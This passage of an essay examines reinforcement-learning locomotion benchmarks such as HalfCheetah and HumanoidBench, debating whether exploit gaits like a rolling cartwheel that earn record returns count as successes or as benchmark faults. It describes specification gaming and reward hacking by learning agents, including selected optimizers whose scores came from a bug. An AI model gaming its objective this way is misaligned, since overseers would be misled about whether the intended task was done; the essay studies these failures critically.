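It is harder to say how much of the speed before the failure was physically sound. HalfCheetah's physics normally advances in steps of 0.01 seconds. At 50 metres per second, the body travels half a metre per step, so corrective pushes from the floor might add speed, as they did for the vibrating soft robots. MuJoCo's documentation also links unstable simulations to rising energy. Replaying the roll with a shorter physics step could settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test. The roll probably relied at first on a gap in the reward, and at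 some unknown speed came to depend on a fault in the simulator as well.

### A success, and a warning about the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues present the cartwheel as a success in the paper's introduction. They write that automatic tuning outperformed human experts, set a new state of the art, and produced an agent "so successful" that it broke the simulator. On the optimizer view, a return too high for the simulator to sustain is an especially good result.

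Four of the paper's eight authors wrote the blog post, which is more critical of the benchmark. Lambert and colleagues call the cartwheel an exploitative solution. They argue that researchers had come to use MuJoCo scores as a surrogate for real-world performance, which left the field's progress "vulnerable to being gamed". Lambert later cited the half-cheetah as a case of over-optimization in *OpenAI's o3*, an Interconnects newsletter post about a language model.

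The post still treats the result as a success. Lambert and colleagues conclude that current algorithms have a much higher ceiling than expected and that the field needs new benchmark tasks. They also say that the best algorithms were already close to the limit of realistic behaviour in MuJoCo. If so, the higher ceiling applies almost entirely to return, and the half-cheetah had little room left to get better at running.

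## The argument that an exploit gait is a success

Calling the cartwheel a success means taking the optimizer view, which comes down to four premises:

1. A benchmark compares training methods. The policies are only a means of comparing them.
2. The stated objective is the whole task. A requirement that is missing from the reward function, the simulator, the episode length and the termination rule is not part of the task.
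3. A policy with a higher return is therefore a better solution, however the body moves.
4. A method that reaches a return other methods missed is a stronger method.

If all four claims hold, an exploit gait with a record return is a success for the method that found it. The claim about higher returns follows from the claim that the code is the whole task. The claim about records needs separate support, because someone could accept that the code is the whole task and still attribute a particular record to luck.

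### A flipped block and a move in Go

The clearest statement of this view is in DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming, in which Krakovna and colleagues look at such behaviour from two perspectives. For people who develop learning algorithms, it is "a good sign", because they want agents that achieve whatever objective they are given. When they train agents on Atari games, they want to know whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks, and it doesn't matter to them whether it uses a loophole.

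People who want a robot to do a particular job see the same behaviour as a problem. Even then, Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the algorithm. They count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so on their account a simulator bug is also the task designer's mistake. They spend most of the post arguing for better specifications. The optimizer view is the algorithm developer's perspective alone, applied to locomotion benchmarks.

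Their main example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the red block upside down instead. If the blocks are equally tall, this raises the bottom face as high as stacking would.

Krakovna and colleagues' example at the other extreme is move 37 from the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. They attribute the difference to the specification. Winning at Go was exactly what AlphaGo's designers wanted, whereas raising a block's bottom face was only a rough substitute for stacking it.

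This is a good argument for the optimizer view. If the same search ability produces a brilliant move under one objective and a flipped block under another, a researcher who wants to measure that ability shouldn't mark it down for the objective's faults. The admission that no objective test separates the two ends of the spectrum also supports this view. A benchmark that scored gaits for soundness would need judges, who would sometimes disagree, whereas anyone can recompute a return.

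The flipped Lego block is weak evidence of a powerful algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues describe picking up and placing the block as the more difficult manoeuvre, so the arm found the easy solution. As with Karl Sims's falling towers, the loophole may have needed less search than the intended behaviour. A defender can reply that the arm got the available reward with less effort, as a good optimizer should. This is fair, but evidence of efficiency doesn't show that the algorithm could have found a hard solution.

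### Functions nobody needs to minimize

Numerical optimization has long used benchmarks in the way the optimizer view recommends. One of its standard test problems is the Rastrigin function of D variables:

f(x) = 10D + Σ [ xᵢ² − 10 cos(2πxᵢ) ]

The Rastrigin function has its lowest value, 0, where every variable is 0. It also has a local minimum near every other point whose coordinates are small whole numbers, so a search that only moves downhill will almost certainly stop at one of those instead. Researchers already know the answer and have no use for it. They run a method on the function to see whether it escapes the local minima.

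*Benchmarking that Matters* (Kononova, van Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes this artificiality as deliberate. Designers choose test functions to isolate one difficulty at a time, not to resemble real problems. A sphere is uninteresting on its own, but comparing a method's results on a sphere and on a very elongated ellipsoid shows how the method performs when some directions are far steeper than others. The ellipsoid should be extremely elongated whether or not such shapes occur in practice.

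Some researchers use HalfCheetah in much the same way. *Posterior Inference with Diffusion Models for High-dimensional Black-box Optimization* (Yun, Om et al., 2025) tested optimizers on Rastrigin and three other functions, with 200 and 400 variables, and on a HalfCheetah task with 102 variables. The linear policies in the random-search study have the same number of weights as that task has variables.

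Jing, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, also used 102 variables. Each method had 1,000 evaluations to maximize the half-cheetah's average forward speed, with the sum of squared torques over 1,000 steps capped at 1,500, a quarter of what the motors can produce. They compared the methods by the best speed found within that limit, regardless of posture or gait.

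But both papers label HalfCheetah a "real-world" task, in contrast to the synthetic functions. The optimizer view doesn't need this label, since a test function can be entirely artificial. The label also fits the half-cheetah poorly. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, which announced the current version, says the robot models date from around 2012 and are not realistic compared with actual robots. A researcher who wants credit for solving a real-world problem has a reason to care how the half-cheetah moves, unlike one who treats it as a 102-variable Rastrigin function.

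### When a low value does not count

Specialists in numerical optimization do discount some good scores. Many classic test functions have their minimum at the centre of the search range, and some methods drift towards the centre regardless of the function, so they find the minimum without searching for it.

Jakub Kůdela's test for this, described in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023), runs a method on 13 functions, moves each function within the search range, and runs the method again. If the errors are on average more than ten times larger after the move, the method has a centre bias. (The average is a geometric mean, so one extreme function cannot dominate it.)

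The problem is common. *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* (Xu, Zhong and Yu, 2026) moved the functions by a tenth of the search range and ran a version of the test on 330 optimizers designed by people. In five dimensions, 149 of the 325 with valid results were biased. The bias can also decide a ranking. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (Ambrosini, 2026) compared optimizers on the original functions and on shifted and rotated versions, and the change reversed the rank of Harris hawks optimization, a popular method.

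I think the cartwheel compares favourably, although one might conclude that it deserves the same treatment because it also gets a high score by a trick.

A centre-biased method moves toward the same point on every function, whereas PETS has no built-in tendency to roll. It plans the actions that its networks predict will earn high reward, and rolling earned high reward with this body.

The lesson from numerical optimization is to vary the problem and test the method again. One of the optimizers that Xu and colleagues flagged began its search at the centre. When they made it start at a random point, its score on functions whose optimum had been shifted fell from 0.50 to 0.23 (on a 0 to 1 scale), so the central start was a sensible choice and not just a trick. They therefore ask whether a feature still helps when the optimum moves.

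That is hard to find out on HalfCheetah, where episodes differ only by small random changes to the starting position and velocity. Good suites of test functions include many shifted, rotated and rescaled instances of each function, which Kononova and colleagues say stops a method from exploiting a fixed position or direction. A defender of the optimizer view should want half-cheetahs with different leg lengths, masses and motor strengths. A tuned method that found the highest-reward gait on each of them, rolling or not, would have passed a test much like Kůdela's.

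### What the score stands in for

The premise that a benchmark compares methods is the least controversial of the four, and Voelcker and colleagues state it outright. But they add that the games or robots in a benchmark are a proxy for another problem that is harder to specify. If that problem is getting machines to walk, a return obtained by exploiting a gap in the half-cheetah's reward may be useless for it, because a real walking task would not have the same gap.

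The best defense of an exploit gait is that the proxy can represent hard search problems in general. A method that gets from running to rolling, even though the gaits in between score lower, might also escape local optima in problems where the better solution is one people want. On this view, the gait itself does not matter, just as the location of the minimum does not matter when an optimizer is tested on the Rastrigin function.

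The cartwheel experiment's finding about short planning horizons is also useful to people who don't want a rolling robot. It helps explain why a method behaves as it does, and Kononova and colleagues regard such explanations as the purpose of academic benchmarking. They object to combining the scores from an academic benchmark suite to pick an overall winner, because its designers didn't choose the functions to represent any class of real problems. The same objection applies to a common use of locomotion scores. Researchers would have to test whether skill on one body carries over to other problems, since a single record doesn't show that it does.

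### The task in words and the task in code

The premise that the code is the whole task is easier to attack, because the people who maintain and use these benchmarks also describe the tasks in words. The Farama Foundation describes the goal of HalfCheetah as making the cheetah "run forward" as fast as possible, and the goal of Hopper as hopping forward. But Hopper's reward has no term for hopping, so a hopper that shuffled along on its foot with its torso high and upright would receive the same reward as one that hopped at the same speed and control cost.

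Researchers often repeat or extend these descriptions. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) says that HalfCheetah requires "a coordinated gait". *A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2017) describes the aim on Hopper as a stable hopping gait that avoids local minima such as diving forward. The warning about diving fits either view, since a dive that ends the episode early also earns a low return, but the code does not require a stable hopping gait.

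Voelcker and colleagues' definition of a benchmark doesn't settle the question. It covers community resources and guidelines for standard use as well as the software, so it could include the written descriptions. But it also requires performance metrics that are fixed in advance and can be used to rank methods, and the only such metric here is the return.

A defender can answer that no training method receives the task description. Random search, PPO and PETS get states and rewards, which don't specify that the half-cheetah should stay on its feet. Ranking methods by a requirement missing from their inputs would reward whichever method happened to be biased towards running. Backtracking, for example, would have discarded stumbling runs even on a task where stumbling led to something everyone wanted.

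This argument works for comparing methods, but it supports only the claim that a method maximized the HalfCheetah return. To report that the method taught a half-cheetah to run, a researcher would have to look at the gait.

### Bugs, cheats and the top speed

If the code is the task, a higher return is a better solution even when it comes from a programming error. The maintainers of these benchmarks evidently don't treat the code as the task. In version 5, the Farama Foundation corrected errors that included a left foot with more than twice the friction of the right on one robot, and a survival bonus that robots received even on steps when they counted as unhealthy. These are errors only if the code is judged against what its designers meant it to do.

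The optimizer view can accommodate such corrections by treating each version as a separate problem. Every method tested on the old version faced the same lopsided feet, so comparing those methods with each other was fair, but their scores are not comparable with scores from version 5. The view is harder to defend when the half-cheetah's speed overflows the simulator. The return is then an invalid number, which is neither higher nor lower than any other return, so the stated objective can no longer rank the results. A defender of the view can count only the returns of completed episodes and treat a crash as a failed run.

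The task revisions in DeepMind's Control Suite went further than fixing errors. *dm_control* (2020) says they were made partly to prevent "cheats", its word for strategies very different from those the designers expected. This looks like a rejection of the optimizer view by people who build benchmarks.

The same passage warns about tasks that turn out much easier than intended. An easy exploit would also spoil a comparison of optimizers, because every method would find it and get the same score. On the optimizer view, designers therefore have good reason to remove exploits that are too easy to find, but no reason to remove one that only the best methods can find.

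The suite's own cheetah shows what designers can do when they want something different. Its reward per step is

r = max(0, min(v/10, 1))

where v is the forward speed in metres per second. The reward stops growing at 10 metres per second, so a cheetah rolling at 50 would earn no more than one running at 10. The formula still doesn't mention posture, and rolling at 10 metres per second would also earn full marks. But the enormous advantage of the roll is gone, and removing it took one line of code. Defenders of the optimizer view can point to this as the right response to an unwanted gait: change the objective, and leave the methods' scores on the old one alone.

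### Tuning, luck and a useful bug

A record score may not show that a method is stronger, even if the coded return is the only measure of a solution. The cartwheel's record and random search's best Humanoid score were both selected from many runs.

Picking the best of many attempts raises a score even if nothing has improved. Xu and colleagues measured this with a language model that wrote 200 optimizers in each run and a program that kept those that scored best on the training functions. The winners' scores fell by about 0.03 on new instances of the same functions.

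Chance accounted for much more of one winner's score. Its code created some candidate solutions without setting their values, which left them at zero. The training functions all had their minimum at or very near zero, so the bug placed these candidates almost exactly on the answer. The optimizer scored 0.80 on centred functions and 0.43 on shifted ones. With the bug fixed, it scored 0.44 on both. Nearly half of its original score on centred functions had come from the bug, which the selection program kept because it raised the score.

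The half-cheetahs that stumbled into a cartwheel were lucky in a different way. The training algorithm still had to learn from the accident, and PETS had to plan the roll repeatedly. A defender can fairly say that exploiting a lucky accident is part of what a good optimizer does. To address other luck and uneven tuning, the defender can recommend equal tuning budgets and fresh seeds for all methods. Luck and tuning can also inflate the score of an ordinary running gait, so they are reasons to measure returns more carefully and have little to do with gaits.

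Rare exploits also make methods harder to compare. Suppose that one training run in ten learns to roll and earns 50,000, while the other nine learn to run and earn 10,000 each. The average is 14,000 and the median is 10,000. A rival method that earns 12,000 on every training run has a lower average but a higher median. The stated objective determines which policy is better, but not how to combine results from several training runs to compare methods. Researchers have to choose a rule for that, preferably before they see the results, and their choice can determine whether a method that occasionally finds an exploit ranks higher.

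### A better score with a steadier gait

Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to the intended outcome. A HalfCheetah result from April 2026 is a limited counterexample to the broader idea that stronger search generally produces stranger motion.

In *GPU-Accelerated Continuous-Time Successive Convexification for Contact-Implicit Legged Locomotion*, a solver plans a whole stretch of movement at once, including when each foot touches the ground. It minimizes the squared torque needed to move the body from a given start to a given end. A second program then follows this plan in the MuJoCo simulator by sampling possible actions and choosing among them. Compared with the same sampling program without a plan, following the plan scored 6.64 percent better on the default HalfCheetah objective,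 reduced the torque cost by 10.52 percent, and produced a visibly steadier gait.

The 6.64 percent margin is hard to interpret because the baseline was not maximizing the objective used for the comparison. Its reward combined the default terms for speed and torque with an extra term that encouraged the feet to alternate. Some of the margin may come from that mismatch. The lower torque is also unsurprising, because the solver had minimized torque.

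Exploit gaits were unlikely to appear in this experiment. The sampling program's limits on the torso's tilt and height ruled out a cartwheel. The test also lasted only 3.2 seconds, or 64 of the usual 1,000 steps, which left little time for a roll to build up speed. The result therefore shows that better planning can improve both the score and the gait when the body has to stay upright, but not that an ordinary run earns the highest return over a full episode.

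A defender of the optimizer view can accept all of this, because the view doesn't judge a method by how strange its gaits are. A strong method will find a strange gait only if one exists that earns a higher return and the rules and episode length allow it. On this view, the planned gait beat its baseline, as the cartwheel beat the run, because it earned a higher return, and its steadiness matters only for what it added to that return.

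## The argument that an exploit gait is a fault in the benchmark

For someone who wants a robot that walks, a steadier gait is worth having even if it earns no extra return. The controller view starts from that preference, and its case against exploit gaits has three premises:

1. A benchmark stands in for a wider class of problems. For locomotion tasks, that class is getting bodies to move well.
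2. An exploit gait earns its return from a gap in the reward or a fault in the simulator that the rest of the class does not share.
3. A score that includes such a return therefore misleads people about how well the method would do on the rest of the class.

Voelcker and colleagues accept the first premise in its general form, but they note that researchers rarely check it, and they do not specify the wider class. Some designers are more specific. In *HumanoidBench*, Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024) offer their tasks as a cheap and safe substitute for experiments on fragile humanoid robots. The original version of *LocoMuJoCo*, a benchmark for learning to walk from recorded motion, says that toy tasks are "steering research toward unrealistic domains".

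The second premise is easy to accept for simulator faults, since no real floor adds speed by pushing a sunken foot back out. The step to the third is weaker than it looks, because it moves from a claim about gaits to a claim about methods. A cartwheel may be useless on a real robot even though the method that found it is very good at training real robots to walk. To show that the score is misleading, a critic needs evidence that methods with higher scores do no better, or do worse, on the problems people care about.

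### What the score is supposed to measure

Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is taken to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which applies the term to AI, quotes Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 explanation that the issue arises when a test is read as a measure of some quality that is "not 'operationally defined'", meaning that nobody can measure it directly. The return on HalfCheetah has a formula, so a researcher who reports it only as a return needs no further evidence. Moving well has no formula, so anyone who treats the return as a measure of it does need evidence. A defender of the optimizer view who treats the return as a measure of skill at hard search problems needs evidence for the same reason.

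*The Benchmark Trap* also uses a scheme from Wallach and colleagues that separates a loose concept, a precise definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. For HalfCheetah, the concept could be moving well, the definition could be running forward fast on its feet, the instrument could be the coded task, and the measurements could be the returns. The cartwheel gets a very high return without meeting the definition, so the fault lies in the coded task.

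*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, lists several kinds of evidence for validity. The tasks should cover the relevant domain. Scores should agree more with scores on related tests than with scores on unrelated ones, and should predict behaviour in use. Repeatability isn't enough. If every run of a method produced a cartwheel at the same speed, the benchmark's scores would be consistent but wouldn't measure running.

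*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 AI benchmarks with related and unrelated tests. Model rankings on one benchmark meant to measure bias agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The same check could help settle the dispute about locomotion. If rankings of methods on HalfCheetah agree best with their rankings on realistic walking robots, the controller view is right about what the score represents. If they agree best with rankings on test functions like Rastrigin, HalfCheetah is mainly a search problem.

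### A walk that lasted two seconds

HumanoidBench has 27 tasks for a simulated Unitree H1, a full-size humanoid robot, fitted with two dexterous hands. Its walking task already contains the posture terms that HalfCheetah lacks. The reward per step is a product of four factors, each at most 1:

r = height × upright × effort × speed

The robot gets full credit for height if its head is at least 1.65 metres high, and for uprightness if its torso is within about 26 degrees of vertical. It gets full credit for speed at 1 metre per second, and going faster earns nothing extra. The effort factor never falls below 0.8.

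In *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) applied predictive control to this task and set the planner to minimize 1 − r. In six runs, the robot collected fairly high rewards for the first two seconds, the normal length of their episodes. When they let the runs continue, the median reward per step dropped almost to zero.

They then gave the planner seven more terms to consider:

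- the height of the head
- the height of the pelvis above the feet
- the velocity of the centre of mass
- whether the centre of mass was above the area between the feet
- how far the body was from a reference posture
- which way it faced
- how hard the motors worked

With these terms, the robot kept the reward at its maximum of 1 throughout the longer run. Meser and colleagues scored both versions with the original HumanoidBench reward, so the second robot's higher score didn't come from a different scoring rule.

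They conclude that the benchmark's rewards are insufficient and its episodes too short. I think the planner's short horizon caused much of the problem. It planned only 0.35 seconds ahead, and a robot can start to topple without losing any reward in that time, because a torso leaning at 20 degrees still gets full credit for uprightness. The balance terms reduced the reward as soon as a fall began, before the end of the fall came within the planning horizon. A longer horizon might have had the same effect under the original reward, but it would have required a lot of computation. Planning eight seconds of walking already took a laptop about 25 minutes.

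The collapse also does not qualify as an exploit gait under the return test, because the stable walk earned more under the stated objective. The search failed to find the better gait, and the episode was too short to reveal the failure.

Even the short episode may not be the benchmark's fault. Sferrazza and colleagues end a walking episode after 1,000 steps and let the robot act 50 times per second, so an episode lasts 20 seconds. Meser and colleagues may have arrived at two seconds by counting 1,000 physics steps, which last 0.002 seconds each, instead of 1,000 actions. In a 20-second episode, a robot that earned almost nothing after the first two seconds would finish with about a tenth of the maximum return, which would clearly distinguish it from a good walker.

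Their experiment with a pushing task is better evidence against the benchmark. The robot has to push a box to a target on a table:

r = 1,000 if the box has arrived − (distance from box to target) − 0.1 × (distance from hand to box)

The episode ends when the box reaches the target. The scoring formula has no posture term and slightly penalizes each step of delay. The robot lunged at the box and ended up in positions from which it could not recover. When Meser and colleagues set another target, it could not continue. A short planning horizon does not explain this, because the planner looked a full second ahead, as long as the whole episode.

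A designer who wants a useful robot would call this a gap in the reward. But the version with posture terms also scored higher on the pushing task, so the lunge wasn't earning extra return. That version received the distances as separate terms too, so it's hard to tell which change helped. The experiment shows that the pushing score doesn't depend on whether the robot stays on its feet, but the lunge isn't an exploit in the strict sense.

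### 449 votes to 2

A comparison of two methods with similar returns gives the controller view firmer support. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*, Hansen, SV and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated humanoid with 56 joints to run down a corridor, jump over hurdles and gaps, get round walls and climb stairs. The reward was proportional to forward speed. Each episode ended after 500 steps, or earlier if any body part other than a foot touched the floor.

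One method, TD-MPC2, learned from the reward alone. The other, Puppeteer, has two parts. A low-level controller first learned to imitate 836 recordings of human movement, and a high-level controller then learned from the reward which movements to command.

Hansen and colleagues showed 46 students ten pairs of clips, two pairs for each task. Each pair had one clip from each method, in random order, and each clip lasted about ten seconds. The students had to choose the more "natural" and "human-like" motion or call the two equal.

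| Task | Return | Votes for Puppeteer | Equal | Votes for TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | similar | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| Hurdles | similar | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Walls | similar | 89 | 2 | 1 |
| Gaps | similar | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Stairs | higher for TD-MPC2 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | | 449 (97.6%) | 9 (2.0%) | 2 (0.4%) |

On four tasks, Puppeteer and TD-MPC2 earned nearly the same return, although people almost unanimously preferred the way Puppeteer moved. On the stairs, TD-MPC2 earned the higher return. It got up them faster by rolling, which Hansen and colleagues describe as reward hacking. They also write that the preference for Puppeteer was especially pronounced on the stairs, but in the full count this was Puppeteer's weakest task, with 86 of 92 votes.

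The students overwhelmingly chose Puppeteer over TD-MPC2, but they were asked which moved more like a person, which favored Puppeteer because only it had learned from recordings of people. The vote is strong evidence that return doesn't measure human likeness. It is much weaker evidence about which method would be better on a robot, because a sound gait that no human uses would probably have lost the vote as well.

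### Looking natural and moving competently

Judging gaits by appearance can even rank them in the wrong order. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) asked four vision-language models, AI models that can assess images, to rate the gait of a simulated humanoid in video clips. The models gave higher ratings to jerkier motion. The correlation between rating and joint acceleration averaged 0.66, with about 100 episodes per model. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models took large limb movements for confidence and small, smooth ones for stiffness.

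These raters were models, so the 46 students may not have made the same mistake. Their mistake still shows that ratings of appearance need validation as much as returns do. Jerky motion wears out motors and is hard for a real robot to reproduce, however it looks on video.

A gait can be judged without raters by comparing it with recorded human motion. The current version of *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) includes measures of the distance between a policy's movements and a reference recording, taken over 11 quantities such as joint positions. This makes the judgement repeatable, but a walk on the elbows would still score badly, however fast and stable it was.

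The controller view is more convincing when its standard is usefulness rather than naturalness. Seo and colleagues applied this standard when they judged their humanoid's first gait unfit for a real robot and concluded that return "may not capture the practical usefulness of learned policies". Usefulness includes staying upright beyond the end of the episode, not overloading the joints, working on hardware, and using the sensors to recover from a push. A gait's appearance does not determine whether it meets these criteria.

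Without such a list, the controller view is also open to criticism. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, reports the complaint that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they are supposed to measure, so nobody can tell whether they measure it. "Moving well" has the same problem if it only means what looks right to the person watching.

### Faulty for one use, harmless for another

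A defender of the optimizer view can accept the Puppeteer vote and still see nothing wrong with the benchmark. Puppeteer and TD-MPC2 tied at maximizing forward speed on four tasks, and TD-MPC2 won on the fifth. If the benchmark is only meant to compare how well methods maximize forward speed, the return is a sufficient measure.

The theory of testing supports this reply. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which adapts that theory to automatic measures of text quality, follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in validating the inferences people draw from a score instead of the test itself. On this account, a benchmark can be faulty only with respect to a particular inference, because the same return can be sound evidence for one inference and worthless for another.

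This leaves the controller view with a weaker but still serious conclusion, that an exploit gait is a fault in the benchmark for any use that depends on how the body moves. The gait is harmless for someone who treats the half-cheetah as a difficult function of 102 variables. HumanoidBench differs from HalfCheetah because its stated aim is to help people working on humanoid robots, and a robot that lunges at a box and can't get up is a failure for that purpose. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers state the intended interpretation and use of scores before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability. For locomotion, that would mean saying whether a higher return is supposed to show better search or better walking.

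### Whether the rankings survive

A benchmark might still rank methods correctly even if its absolute scores are meaningless. If every method found the same exploit and gained the same number of points from it, the best method for ordinary walking would still come first. People who only want to choose between methods could then ignore the exploit.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption on a wheeled robot that had to navigate to a given point in a room. They scanned a real laboratory to make a virtual copy, then ran nine navigation models in both. A robot that hit a wall in the simulator could slide along it, while the real robot stopped. The models had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts through space that a real robot couldn't enter.

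With the settings from a 2019 public competition, the correlation between success in simulation and success in the laboratory was only 0.18. For a second score, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, but when Kadian and colleagues ranked the models by that score, 9 of the 36 pairs changed places between simulation and reality. After they changed a few settings, including the one that allowed sliding, the two correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.88, and the number of reversed pairs fell to five.

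The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because they chose the new settings to maximize the correlation for the same nine models. The robot also had wheels, so the numbers don't apply to walking. But the reason for the reversals could easily apply to legged robots. Methods differ in how much they rely on an exploit, and those that rely on it most lose the most performance when it disappears.

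*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found an even larger mismatch for robot arms and hands. Results on an existing simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with results on real robots, compared with 0.895 for a simulation built to match the real conditions. A difference in conditions caused that gap, with no exploit involved, so rankings can also fail for more ordinary reasons.

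Rankings can also hold up. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations*, the TD3 and SAC policies covered about 100 metres in ten seconds, while the PPO policies covered about 60. The faster policies also had more athletic gaits, so the scores alone would have identified the right methods. With the Unitree G1, however, the choice of reward determined whether PPO or FastTD3 looked better. Researchers have to check each benchmark separately, because the return alone can't show whether its ranking holds up.

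### Repairs that open new gaps

Repairing the task is the natural response to an exploit, but a repair changes the stated objective, and the new objective can have its own gaps.

For example, Dharna and colleagues recount that the first arena in the hide-and-seek game built in MuJoCo had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The designers enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders later pushed ramps through the new walls, so the fix for one exploit became part of another.

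Penalties on a gait can have similar side effects. Fu and colleagues penalized fast joint motion more heavily to make their humanoid move more smoothly. The resulting policy moved a few joints and held the rest nearly still. Joint speed was 35 percent lower than with an earlier method, but torque was 6 percent higher. Joint acceleration was 26 to 32 percent lower than with three other baselines, but episodes were shorter, so the smoother humanoid fell sooner. A benchmark that added a smoothness score without checking for falls would have scored this as an improvement.

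An upright term must set a limit on tilt. HumanoidBench allows 26 degrees, which is enough for a fall to begin, but a stricter limit would penalize leaning forward in the benchmark's running task, which uses the same term. Capping the reward for speed also has a drawback, because methods that reach the cap are tied. The same methods rank differently on the Gym and DeepMind versions of Hopper, and bounded rewards are one of the differences between the two versions.

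Termination rules exclude some gaits, such as the glide on the hips, but they also affect learning. Dharna and colleagues explain that without a termination rule, a humanoid may walk well for ten seconds, fall, and thrash until the episode ends, which lowers the return that the training method credits to the good steps. Ending the episode at the fall makes those steps easier to learn from.

A rule can also fail to prevent the behavior it targets. Hansen and colleagues observed that TD-MPC2's behavior became highly unrealistic without the rule that only its feet could touch the floor. With the rule, it still rolled up the stairs. They don't explain why the rule didn't prevent this, but perhaps the steps didn't count as floor.

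Designers can only test a repair against the methods they have. *dm_control* adds that when DeepMind's team revised the Control Suite, they also required at least one agent to solve each task correctly. A stronger later method may still find a gap that earlier agents missed. Dharna and colleagues advise that new objectives "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation".

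## Whether a high return shows that a controller was learned

A body can move normally, without exploiting anything, and still fall at the first bump because its policy never learned to react to one. Engineers use "control" to mean measuring what is happening and correcting it to stay on course despite disturbances, not just producing motion. A thermostat controls a room's temperature in this sense because, unlike a heater on a timer, it responds to how warm the room is.

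HalfCheetah needs six torques at every step, and a program can choose them in three ways:

- Open-loop control reads them from a list written before the episode starts. A full episode needs a list of 6,000 numbers, and the readings from the body have no effect on it.
- Closed-loop control computes them from the current readings, a_t = π(s_t), where s_t is the body's state at step t. The weight tables from random search work this way.
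- Predictive control, as in PETS, takes them from a plan that it remakes at every step.

*A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2024) classes predictive control as closed-loop because each new plan starts from a fresh measurement. But a planner that predicts with the same simulator that moves the body has learned nothing, and its model has no errors to correct for. Feedback also doesn't guarantee good control, since the HumanoidBench planner replanned throughout and its robot still fell over.

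### A recording can earn the same return

Suppose a policy runs for one episode in a simulator with no randomness, and a program records its torques. The program then replays them from the same starting state without reading any sensors. At each step, the recorded torques move the body to the same next state as before, so the next recorded torques are still the right ones. The replay therefore earns the same return as the original episode, whatever policy produced it.

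In HalfCheetah, only slight variation in the starting position and velocity prevents a recorded sequence of actions from reproducing a run exactly. These small differences can grow with each footfall, so a long recording may fail from a new start. But nothing external disturbs the body after the start.

Eberhard and colleagues present a training method that learns a fixed list of actions directly. They point out that this is much easier than learning a controller, because the method has to find one action per time step instead of one for every state the body might reach. With no disturbances, a fixed list can swing up an inverted pendulum flawlessly.

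Blind playback can work outside a simulator too. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025), a learning program adjusted a real fluid flow to change the drag it produced. The experimenters replayed each recorded series of actions five times without sensor readings. Under matched, stabilized conditions, the average result was similar to the live policy's. Observing the flow had helped the program find a good policy but wasn't needed to repeat the behaviour.

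One way to test a benchmark is to try commands that ignore the body's state. If they earn a return comparable to that of learned policies, a return at that level is not evidence that a policy uses feedback. If they score badly, that does not show that feedback is necessary, because there may be better commands of this kind that nobody has found.

### Nineteen numbers and a clock

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, ran this test on five Gymnasium tasks. They made each joint swing back and forth on a timer:

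desired angle of joint i = aᵢ × sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

Here aᵢ is the size of the swing, bᵢ its centre and φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one rate while the sine is positive and at another while it is not, and all joints share these two rates. For HalfCheetah, this gives 19 numbers: six swing sizes, six centres, five timings (the first is fixed at zero) and two rates. Mania and colleagues' linear policies have 102. Raffin and colleagues chose the 19 numbers with CMA-ES, a search method that used only the return of each episode.

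The table gives average returns over ten seeds. Every method had one million simulation steps, except the oscillators in the last column, which had three million. Ant is a four-legged body, and Swimmer is a jointed chain in a fluid.

| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | Random search | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
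| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

With equal budgets, the oscillators beat PPO on three of the five tasks and had the best score of all on Swimmer. SAC beat them easily on the other four. (PPO's entries for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, down to the standard error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.)

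Some of these comparisons make the oscillators look better than they are. PPO's return of 1,770 on HalfCheetah came after one million steps, which is only 1,000 episodes. TRPO, an older relative of PPO, once needed 4,250 episodes to reach 3,430, so PPO's score is an early one. On Hopper, standing still for the whole episode earns 1,000, so the oscillators' 1,241 is weak evidence that they learned to hop.

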